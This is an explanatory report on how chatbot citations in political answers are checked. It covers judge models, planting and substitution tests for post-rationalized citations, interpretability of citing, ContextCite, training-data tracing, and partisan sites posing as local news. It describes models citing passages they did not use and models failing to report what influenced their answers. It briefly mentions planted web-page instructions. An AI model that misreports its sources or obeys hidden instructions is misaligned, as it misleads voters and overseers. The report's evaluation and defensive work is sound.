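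The choice of labels can change the result as much as the choice of model. The claim that the Harbour Party would cap all rent increases at 3% overstates page 41, so a strict yes-or-no rule would mark it as unsupported. *InsightRAG* (2026) labels such claims as partially supported, then counts partial support as "supported" in its main figure. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in their survey, so anyone comparing two companies' support rates should first check what each company counted as support.

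Judges tend to be too strict. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators reviewed a judge's verdicts on 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations. One agreed with 91% of the verdicts and the other with 89%, and in every disagreement the annotator thought the quotation supported the claim more strongly than the judge had found. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it labeled borderline cases "overstated".

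Judges are better at catching real errors. Leung and colleagues deliberately altered many of their claims, and the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plain negations. Operators who screen answers with a judge should therefore have people reread the rejected sentences before deleting them, and also reread a sample of the accepted ones.

Two judges can also disagree about how common errors are. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two models checked the same cited medical papers using only their titles and abstracts. One classified 15.9% of the papers as not supporting the claim, and the other classified 10.6% that way.

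For political answers, the most important distinction is between a page that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't mention it. The judge and human experts agreed least on this distinction in *LLMpedia* (2026). Its software changes a verdict from "refuted" to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the claims first marked as refuted. Wahlweise made a similar mistake when it counted a manifesto that didn't mention strikes as disagreeing. If the Harbour Party's manifesto doesn't mention a rent freeze, it supports neither "the party wants a freeze" nor "the party opposes a freeze".

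### Softened pledges, dropped conditions and opponents' descriptions

Some political distortions can pass these checks even when the software works as designed.

An entailment check tests whether the cited page implies the chatbot's sentence, so it can miss a weakened pledge. Suppose the manifesto states, "We will cap rent increases at 3% a year in social housing," and the chatbot writes, "The Harbour Party is open to limits on some rents." A party that promises a cap is open to limits, so the check should pass the sentence, even though it leaves out the 3% figure and the firm commitment. The check can catch an exaggerated pledge more easily. If the manifesto promised only to examine a cap, it wouldn't imply that the party would introduce one.

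To find weakened pledges, the judge must also check whether the sentence leaves out a commitment, figure or deadline that would change how a voter understands the policy. A person can look for weakened pledges by comparing the verbs, since "will", "aims to" and "will consider" express different levels of commitment.

Models may soften some positions more than others. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet gave a document's claim as written 66.7% of the time when the document opposed the position the model was expected to favour, 32 percentage points lower than when the document supported that position. The experiment didn't use party manifestos, but if the effect carries over to them, chatbots would report the positions of parties with unpopular or disputed views less exactly than those of other parties, and a judge built on a similar model might not detect this.

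A dropped condition such as "in social housing" is easy to detect when it is in the same sentence as the pledge, but much harder when it is elsewhere in the manifesto. For example, the introduction might make all new housing measures depend on a balanced budget. Page 41 would then support "the party would cap rent increases in social housing at 3% a year" word for word, but if the system had retrieved only that page, neither the model nor the judge would receive the condition. It helps to send the judge the chapter heading, the neighbouring paragraphs and any general conditions. A manifesto is short enough for an operator to mark the general conditions by hand.

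An opponent's description of a party is the most deceptive case, because the answer can match the cited page word for word. Suppose a Tide Party leaflet contains the sentence "The Harbour Party would freeze every rent in the country." If the chatbot writes the same sentence and links to the leaflet, an entailment check finds an exact match. The answer also passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues, since "According to the leaflet, the Harbour Party would freeze every rent" is true. Yet it presents an opponent's attack as the Harbour Party's own policy. The same can happen with a newspaper article that quotes the Tide Party's leader, where the speaker's name may appear two paragraphs above the quotation.

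An operator can reduce this risk by labelling every passage with its speaker or publisher and giving the judge those labels. The judge should then check who made the statement as well as its content. For a claim about what the Harbour Party proposes, only a passage from the party itself, or a report that quotes the party directly, should count as full support.

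## Checking that the model used the source it cites

A model can write a claim from memory and then cite a page that happens to match, a practice called post-rationalization. Comparing the claim with the page can't reveal this, so researchers change the passages the model receives and see how its answer changes.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Under the definition that Wallat and colleagues proposed in 2024, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

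1. The document is one that the system retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

In post-rationalization, a model answers from memory and then picks a document to cite. This violates the causal condition, and the document may not even support the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document about the city's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model would give its own memory as the source or omit the citation.

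The definition leads to two kinds of test. In the substitution test, researchers change the relevant fact in the cited document and check whether the answer changes too, as it normally should. In the planting test, they add irrelevant words to another document. If the answer stays the same, the citation should still point to the original document.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the first planting test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model used five passages to answer each question from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers then appended a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and had the model answer again. The phrase carried no facts on its own, so they treated a citation to the altered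 passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen it at random, 55% when the answer already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. This is the highest of the three rates, and it comes from inputs that the researchers altered to provoke the failure, so it is not an estimate for ordinary answers. The percentages also appear to exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. Including those cases would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%.

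#### The controlled repeat

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For example, when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

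For each claim, software picked the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to a passage that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. After the rerun, it found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim and checked whether that sentence now cited the altered passage.

| Question set | Passages | Claims tested | Citation moved |
|---|---|---|---|
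| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

The model, prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so the differences come from the questions and passages. RAGTruth uses web text and leads to longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these lowers the rate. Either way, a rate measured on one question set doesn't describe a model in general.

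#### How one variant produced a false 79–90%

Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original test lacked, which was to run the same input without the planted words. The effect of planting is then the difference between two rates:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second rate is zero because the researchers chose a passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim, and removing the four words restores the original input. The planted words therefore account for all of the 14.0%.

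The control matters much more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without planted words, the citation rate was 100%, because the researchers selected these passages for being cited already. With planted words, the rate fell to between 79% and 90% when the software counted a citation to the passage anywhere in the new answer. Without the control, those figures would look like widespread post-rationalization. When the software counted only citations attached to the claim that supplied the words, the effect of planting was between 10.6 and 19.7 percentage points.

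Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure also involved passages the answer already cited. They say they matched each citation to the original phrase, so their figure may not share this flaw, but they report no control run that would confirm this.

#### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model. Those teams used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, in 12.8% to 14.7% of Natural Questions cases, even though this training could have taught them to rely on their sources. One agent, R-Search, did worse than the original model on RAGTruth, at 5.9%.

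The comparison would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but not one of two or three. It also gave fixed passages to agents that normally search for themselves, so it can't rule out a benefit during live searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, since an agent received the full reward for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever planted words change a citation.

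#### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The original citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful, and the rerun shows only that four matching words could move the citation to another passage. A citation that doesn't change may also be unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that the altered passage does contain words from the claim, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

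The weakness still matters in politics, where pages often repeat each other's wording. If a Tide Party leaflet quotes the phrase "cap rent increases at 3%" to attack it, the leaflet could be wrongly cited in place of the Harbour Party's manifesto.

### Changing a fact in every passage

The substitution test checks whether the model took its answer from the retrieved passages or from memory. Suppose an operator changes 3% to 4% everywhere in the passages about the Harbour Party's rent cap and asks the same question again. If the model now writes 4%, it took the figure from the passages, and if it still writes 3%, it used its memory. If the answer contains neither figure or both, the test is inconclusive.

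Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied this test to 800 factual questions per model, mostly by changing dates. Of the claims they could decide, these shares came from memory:

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% |
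| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% |

For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages dated it to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B cited three of those passages but gave the true year, 1977, so its answer was correct but unfaithful to its sources. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is wrong but faithful to the edited text.

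Readers couldn't have told such answers apart by checking for a citation. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

#### How the test affects the rate

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. They first changed the text but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

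The rate also depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% with dates two to five years off, 8.2% with dates 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% with dates more than a century off. It is sensible for a model to reject an impossible date, so the rates for small changes are the better guide to ordinary answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate for small changes was 8.5%.

In about a quarter of its answers, the same 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value from the edited passage, gave the one it had memorized, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, which is reasonable, but excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. They also discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which neither value appeared, and those cases might differ from the rest.

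#### Two tests of different failures

Planting measures whether matching words can change which passage a model cites, and substitution measures whether a fact in the answer came from the passages. A model could take the 3% from page 41 but cite a leaflet that repeats the phrase, passing the substitution test and failing the planting test. Another could produce the 3% from its training data and cite page 41 every time, with the opposite result. The 14.0% and 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B therefore measure different things, and can't be added together or treated as estimates of the same rate.

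#### Why entailment checks missed the claims from memory

Abbas and colleagues gave the edited passages and the answers to an entailment model, the kind of software operators use to check citation support. They measured its performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as less well supported than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six language models, where random guessing would score 0.5. Three other entailment models did no better overall.

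The proposed explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. That fits ordinary use but not this experiment, because the passages contradicted the remembered value. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims it wrote from passages did. Searching the cited passages for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models should be able to detect a mismatch such as 1952 versus 1977, but in this experiment they failed to.

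In ordinary use, the source usually doesn't contradict the model's memory. If both the manifesto and the model's memory give 3%, the manifesto supports the claim wherever the model got the figure, and even a perfect entailment check would pass it. This limit follows from the definition of faithfulness, so better checking software won't remove it.

### Why warnings would mostly be false alarms

Other signals do better than entailment. The best ones in the comparison measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word or number. If the model would confidently write "1977" without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests the number came from memory. These signals had an average AUROC of about 0.79. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of them fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the software also had to find the suspect number in the answer.

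Such a signal measures what a model knows, not what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given the edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

Claims from memory are also fairly rare, which makes them hard to flag accurately. Take 1,000 claims at the 8.2% rate, so that 82 come from memory. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the claims from memory (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 75% of the others (its specificity). These are illustrative figures, not those of a particular product. The detector flags about 57 of the 82 claims from memory, but also about 230 of the 918 claims from passages:

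share of flags that are right = 57 / (57 + 230) ≈ 20%

Only about one in five of the detector's flags is correct. At Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 15.7%, about one in three of the same detector's flags would be correct, and at the smallest Qwen model's rate of 1.2%, about one in thirty would be.

Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful each error is. If missing a claim made from memory is *c* times as harmful as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If 20% of flags are correct, *c* has to be more than 4. When Abbas and colleagues treated both errors as equally harmful, flagging wasn't worthwhile for any of their six models, because at most 45% of flags were correct. An operator could still use the flags internally to decide which claims to put through a substitution test, since a false flag there only means running the model once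 more. Showing the flags to voters would mostly cast doubt on sound citations.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

The planting and substitution tests change the input and observe the output. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) instead examines which parts of a model lead it to write a citation. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rate of claims from memory in the substitution test.

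The researchers asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and ran each one twice, once with a relevant sentence as the source document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda.") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it. At the end of each answer, they measured how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

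They then used activation patching to find the parts responsible. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. The researchers copied some activations from one run into the other, left everything else alone and measured how far the preference for the bracket shifted:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

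Each term is the strength of that preference. If it were +4 with the relevant sentence, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after patching, the score would be 0.5, so the copied activations would account for half the difference.

#### The name-matching shortcut

The results suggest that the model takes a shortcut by linking "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. An early layer first enriches the model's representation of the name where it appears in the document. The question's text was identical in both runs, yet copying the activation for "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. The middle layers then process the signal, and later layers raise the score of the bracket. The activations for the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel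 with answering.

The researchers confirmed that the parts of the model they had found control citing. Strengthening these parts by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out and hardly affected the correctness of its answers. Weakening some of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. A developer could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

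#### The limits of the study

The study covers one model, mostly with a single document and a single fact. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the claim that answering and citing run in parallel is an inference. The relevant documents contained both the name and the answer, while the irrelevant ones were sentences about other facts. To show that a matching name is enough, Van Dort and Heuss would need to test documents that mention Uganda but not its capital.

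That missing case is common in political answers. Almost every page about the Harbour Party names the party, including pages that don't mention its rent policy. No experiment has yet tested whether the shortcut works there too. If it does, the model could cite a page because it names the right party, even if the page doesn't contain the pledge.

### Tracing an answer to the supplied passages

Someone tracing an answer may want to know which passage shaped a particular sentence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it. Ordinary citations provide corroborative attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for contributive attribution.

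ContextCite splits the supplied text into sentences and removes a random selection of them. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what remains, and repeats this with other random selections. If *p* is the probability of the statement, the tool fits a simple formula to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and its weight *w*₁ is its estimated influence. Suppose the chatbot has a 90% chance of writing "3%" with the pledge in its input and a 10% chance without it. Removing the pledge lowers the left side of the formula from 2.2 to −2.2, so the pledge gets a weight of about 4.4. Usually only a few sentences matter, and the fitting method sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

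ContextCite can find a passage that the model misread, which a support check can't do. If the chatbot wrongly writes that the cap covers all tenants, no page supports the claim, but ContextCite may still show that the sentence on page 41 led to it. It can also expose hidden instructions on a web page, such as an instruction to report that a candidate has dropped out. In tests with two small models, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

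ContextCite is poor at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the retrieved passages. If no sentence has much influence, the claim may have come from memory, or several passages may contain the same fact, so that removing one changes little. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on their Qwen2.5-7B claims, and it scored 0.507, no better than chance. They point out that deleting a passage only removes support, whereas substitution forces the model to choose between two values. ContextCite also needs the passages and the model's token probabilities, so a voter can't run it on a commercial chatbot's answer.

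### Tracing an answer to the training text

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches the other possible origin of an answer, the model's training data. It keeps word-for-word matches that are long or contain rare words, then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well they fit the question and answer. When a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a document and follow its address to the original web page.

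For a political claim, OLMoTrace could show that a striking phrase was circulating in campaign material before the model used it. A match isn't evidence that the material caused the model's wording, though, and the tool doesn't help much with paraphrases, because any changed word breaks a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on excerpts of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on excerpts of more than 15. A chatbot's summary of a manifesto changes at least as much of the wording as renaming variables does.

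Influence functions estimate how much each training document shaped an answer, without relying on matching words. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. Both methods need access to the training data, so they can't be used on the chatbots that most voters use.

### Asking the model what it relied on

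The easiest approach is to ask the model to disclose what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested this on eleven leading models in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), using questions to which a user had added a suggested answer. The model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four tries without it.

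Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of such cases, but also in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. A model's statement that it relied on page 41 is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Training can make models better at reporting which suggestions influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own answers, after correcting the final line of each to match what the reruns had shown. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model named and the share of other suggestions that it correctly left out. Guessing scores 0.50. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The training also covered retrieved passages. On passages from another benchmark that argued for a wrong answer, accuracy rose from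 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

These models still made a mistake in about one in six responses. The researchers warn that readers may take a statement such as "relied on: none" as proof, and recommend rerunning the model without each source when the stakes are high.

### How well the results apply to political answers

These experiments all used factual questions with short answers, not party positions, and mostly tested open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Command R+ was much larger, but it dates from 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but only with user suggestions, not citations. Larger Qwen models made claims from memory more often, but nobody has shown that this trend continues in models many times larger.

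Qwen2.5-7B used its memory for 13.2% of the claims it could have answered without passages, compared with 2.9% of the others. This suggests that a chatbot is more likely to answer from memory about a famous party's long-standing policy than about a new local party's pledge. This becomes a problem when the famous party changes its policy, because the remembered answer will be out of date.

The operator of a manifesto chatbot doesn't have to rely on these rates, because it can run a substitution test on its own system:

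1. Choose pledges that contain a figure or a date, and record the chatbot's normal answers.
2. In a private copy of the corpus, change each value slightly, including in headings, summaries and any other document that repeats it.
3. Ask the same questions several times with both the original and the altered corpus.
4. Count how often the chatbot gives the altered value, the original value, both or neither.

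The change to the source needs to be small because a model may have good reason to reject an implausible figure, such as a rent cap of 300%. The test is harder to run on a chatbot that searches the open web, since the operator would have to intercept and edit every page before the model receives it. It also works only for claims with a clear value to replace, so it can't show why a chatbot described a party as "wary of regulating landlords".

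### Whether support is all a voter needs

One objection is that a voter needs only a page that supports the claim, and that whether the page influenced the answer interests engineers but shouldn't matter to voters. If page 41 of the current manifesto promises to cap rent increases in social housing at 3%, an answer that says so is right, and the voter can confirm it there. On this view, the model has done nothing wrong, just as a librarian does nothing wrong by remembering a fact and then finding a page to prove it.

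For an exact pledge, checking that the cited source supports the answer is largely enough. Someone who has checked the figure, the conditions and the date of the manifesto gains little from learning that the model had also memorized them. The same check can also catch errors caused by outdated training data.

The objection is weaker for descriptions and summaries. A chatbot could write that the Harbour Party "would protect tenants from steep rent rises" or that it "would restrict what landlords can charge". Page 41 supports both sentences for social housing, but they leave different impressions. If the wording came from memory, it may reflect years of commentary by the party's supporters or opponents, which the citation doesn't show. A reader who opens the manifesto will find the pledge and may assume the framing is also the party's.

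Evidence suggests that training data can carry political positions into a model's answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined samples of the training data for three families of open models. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The researchers also had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting quizzes. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in the data at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

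A correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the documents caused the positions, particularly since the datasets leaned in similar directions on each issue. Changing the training data provides stronger evidence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of state media articles, cites a study that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. In that study, further training on such material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

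Neither result shows that memory shaped a particular sentence about a party, and a model can also pick up slanted wording from the pages it retrieves. But someone can find those pages in the operator's records, while wording from memory leaves no such record. The operator can reduce the problem by having the chatbot quote a party's own words when describing the party's outlook, although the model still chooses which words to quote.

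## Finding out who is behind the cited page

In October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported that it had asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR found only 16 stories on it, all about McCann.

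A citation like this can pass every test described so far without the reader learning that the site promotes the candidate it describes. A site that covers only one candidate also can't show that his plan is more detailed than his opponents', which was ChatGPT's reason for putting him first.

### From the cited page to the first publication

Someone tracing a political claim therefore has to continue past the cited page:

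1. Find the owner. Look for an organisation's name at the bottom of the page, in the About page and in the privacy policy, and look up when the domain was first registered.
2. Find the funder. Search the public libraries of political adverts that platforms such as Meta maintain, and the financial disclosures of political groups.
3. Find the author. Search for the name elsewhere, and note when a political article has no byline.
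4. List the page's own sources for the claim, such as documents, data or interviews.
5. Open those sources in turn until you reach the first publication, such as a record of a vote or the party's own text.

If the chatbot cites the Renters' Voter Guide for the Harbour Party's rent cap, the first steps lead to the landlords' association behind the guide, and the last two lead to page 41 of the party's manifesto. The reader can then rely on the manifesto for the pledge and treat anything the guide adds as the association's opinion.

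#### The Alaska Navigator

Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* traces the Alaska Navigator, which bills itself as independent news, to One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the main election fund of the Senate Republicans. The newsletter's reporters found in Meta's disclosures that One Nation had paid for adverts promoting the site's articles. Small, faint type at the bottom of the website confirms that One Nation also owns it.

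Other records showed that the site's domain dated from 20 March 2026, although it carried an article dated January, which made the site look older. According to the site's source code, someone had added that article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. Through the advert disclosures, the reporters also found five similar sites in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and New Hampshire. One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Meta adverts for the six sites.

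Following the page's own sources also exposed an overstated claim. An article without a byline credited Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican in a close race, with "leading efforts to combat fentanyl trafficking". Its only evidence was his vote for a 2025 fentanyl law, which 84 senators voted for. Sullivan didn't sponsor the law and wasn't one of its 16 original co-sponsors. He joined as a co-sponsor about a week before it passed the Senate. A chatbot could repeat the article's claim and cite it accurately, even though the voting record supports only the much weaker claim that Sullivan backed the law.

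The search for funders stops at One Nation, because American law doesn't require this type of nonprofit to name its donors.

#### When the evidence is weaker

Sometimes ownership can only be inferred. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026) examines the California Courier, which shares its name with a 67-year-old Armenian-American publication and discloses no owner. The reporters found that one of its few named writers described himself elsewhere as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, a conservative group. The Courier's Facebook page also promoted a documentary one hour after the foundation did. Neither organisation replied to questions. These clues suggest a connection but don't prove ownership. One Nation, by contrast, acknowledges the Navigator on the site itself. Tracers should record how they established each connection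 so that others don't repeat a guess as fact.

It also matters to investigate a cited site quickly, because it may soon go offline. Columbia Journalism Review's *One Super PAC's Curious Reliance on a Short-Lived, Lavishly Funded Quasi-News Site* describes the Main Street Sentinel, whose domain dates from 17 February 2022. The Wayback Machine last captured a working version less than a year later. By then the site had benefited from over $1.4 million in advertising that the magazine couldn't trace to a funder.

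Financial disclosures can show who funds a website when the site itself doesn't. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Non-Profits and PACs*, researchers used them to identify groups that spent $14 million in 2021 and 2022 on Metric Media, a network of sites with names like Maine Business Daily. But disclosures usually appear long after the spending, so they are more useful to a researcher than to someone voting next week.

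Examining the page itself more closely doesn't seem to help much. The Markup describes an experiment in which Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed people real local news sites and Metric Media sites. Some participants also got a tip sheet telling them to look for signs such as a credible mission page, but even they didn't strongly prefer the real sites, probably because whoever builds an imitation can also write a credible mission page. Adverts, registration records and votes are harder to fake because somebody else keeps them.

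### The Ballot Brief

Before the midterms, a little-known voter guide called the Ballot Brief became a common source for chatbots. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests. These percentages count answers that cite the site at least once, and such an answer can still take most of its content from elsewhere.

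The first step of the procedure fails on the site itself. In what appears to be its About page, in a copy from June 2026, The Ballot Brief calls itself "nonpartisan by design" and promises visible sourcing, but names no owner, funder or author. Werdmuller identifies Ben Torres Ezrick as the person who controls it. Torres Ezrick was most recently chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service that Werdmuller calls far-right. According to Werdmuller, Torres Ezrick set out to influence how chatbots answer election questions and built the guide with AI and little oversight.

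The owner's career is a good reason to check the guide for slant, but it isn't evidence of slant. The mistakes the Post found don't obviously favour either party, and they look like the errors of an automated process that nobody checked. The site had merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed several House members with the wrong committee jobs. It also credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office.

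Copilot repeated the guide's mistake about Husted. Such an unusual shared error suggests copying, much as an altered figure does in a substitution test, but Copilot and the guide could both have taken it from a third page.

Anyone could have caught this mistake by comparing the date of the vote with the date Husted took office. Better sources were also available, because the Ballot Brief's pages link to election offices and to established guides such as Ballotpedia and Vote411, but Copilot cited the unreviewed intermediary instead. Claude's citation patterns changed between two rounds of one newspaper's tests, so an operator can't assume that a chatbot will keep citing the same sources throughout a campaign.

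### Partisan sites that resemble local news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, published an audit of chatbots in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan.

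The published percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

One answer changes a chatbot's score by about four percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large to be due to chance. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if other links followed at the end.

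The choice of questions limits what the 48.2% can show. If the analysts wrote them around subjects that the twelve sites had covered, as the design suggests, the chatbots had more chances to cite those sites than a typical election question would give them. The audit shows that chatbots often fail to recognise such a site when it has a relevant article, but the 48.2% isn't an estimate of how often election answers in general cite one.

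NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Politico didn't repeat the test independently, but NPR's findings make the result more believable. ChatGPT cited a network of imitation local news sites in 19 of NPR's test answers about competitive House races, also about half of the total. Each of the network's ten sites promotes one Democrat, and Bot Mutiny adds that each of those candidates is also the sole subject of a second site with opinion articles. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, linked the ten sites to a larger group of 37. NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

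#### Do chatbots favour one side's outlets?

In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers (61) and right-leaning ones in 11.9% (20). These add up to the 81 answers that cited any partisan site, so apparently no answer cited both kinds, and a voter who got a Democratic group's account of a race didn't also get the Republican one from a comparable site.

This doesn't show that the chatbots prefer the left. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published far more often in the period it examined. To measure a preference, a researcher would have to compare each side's share of the citations with its share of the pages available:

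relative preference = (left citations / right citations) / (left pages / right pages)

The citations here have a ratio of about 3 to 1. If the left-leaning sites had also published three times as many relevant pages, dividing the citation ratio by the page ratio would give about 1, meaning no preference. This figure can't be calculated without the page counts.

The other evidence doesn't point to a stable lean either. In the Icelandic study by Einarsson and colleagues, the rightward lean of the cited outlets disappeared within days. The chatbots seem to reflect whoever has recently published the most usable pages on a question, which gives both parties a reason to publish more such pages. The Kalamazoo Beacon even labels its pieces as "news articles" in its source code, which software can read but visitors normally don't see.

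*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) ranked Perplexity highest for the credibility of its sources, and found that GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics. A year later, Perplexity cited partisan imitations in its answers to 13 of NewsGuard's 24 questions. The two tests used different questions, and products change quickly, but a chatbot that cites credible sources on average evidently won't always recognise a partisan imitation when the site is new and covers a local race.

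### Pages that AI wrote

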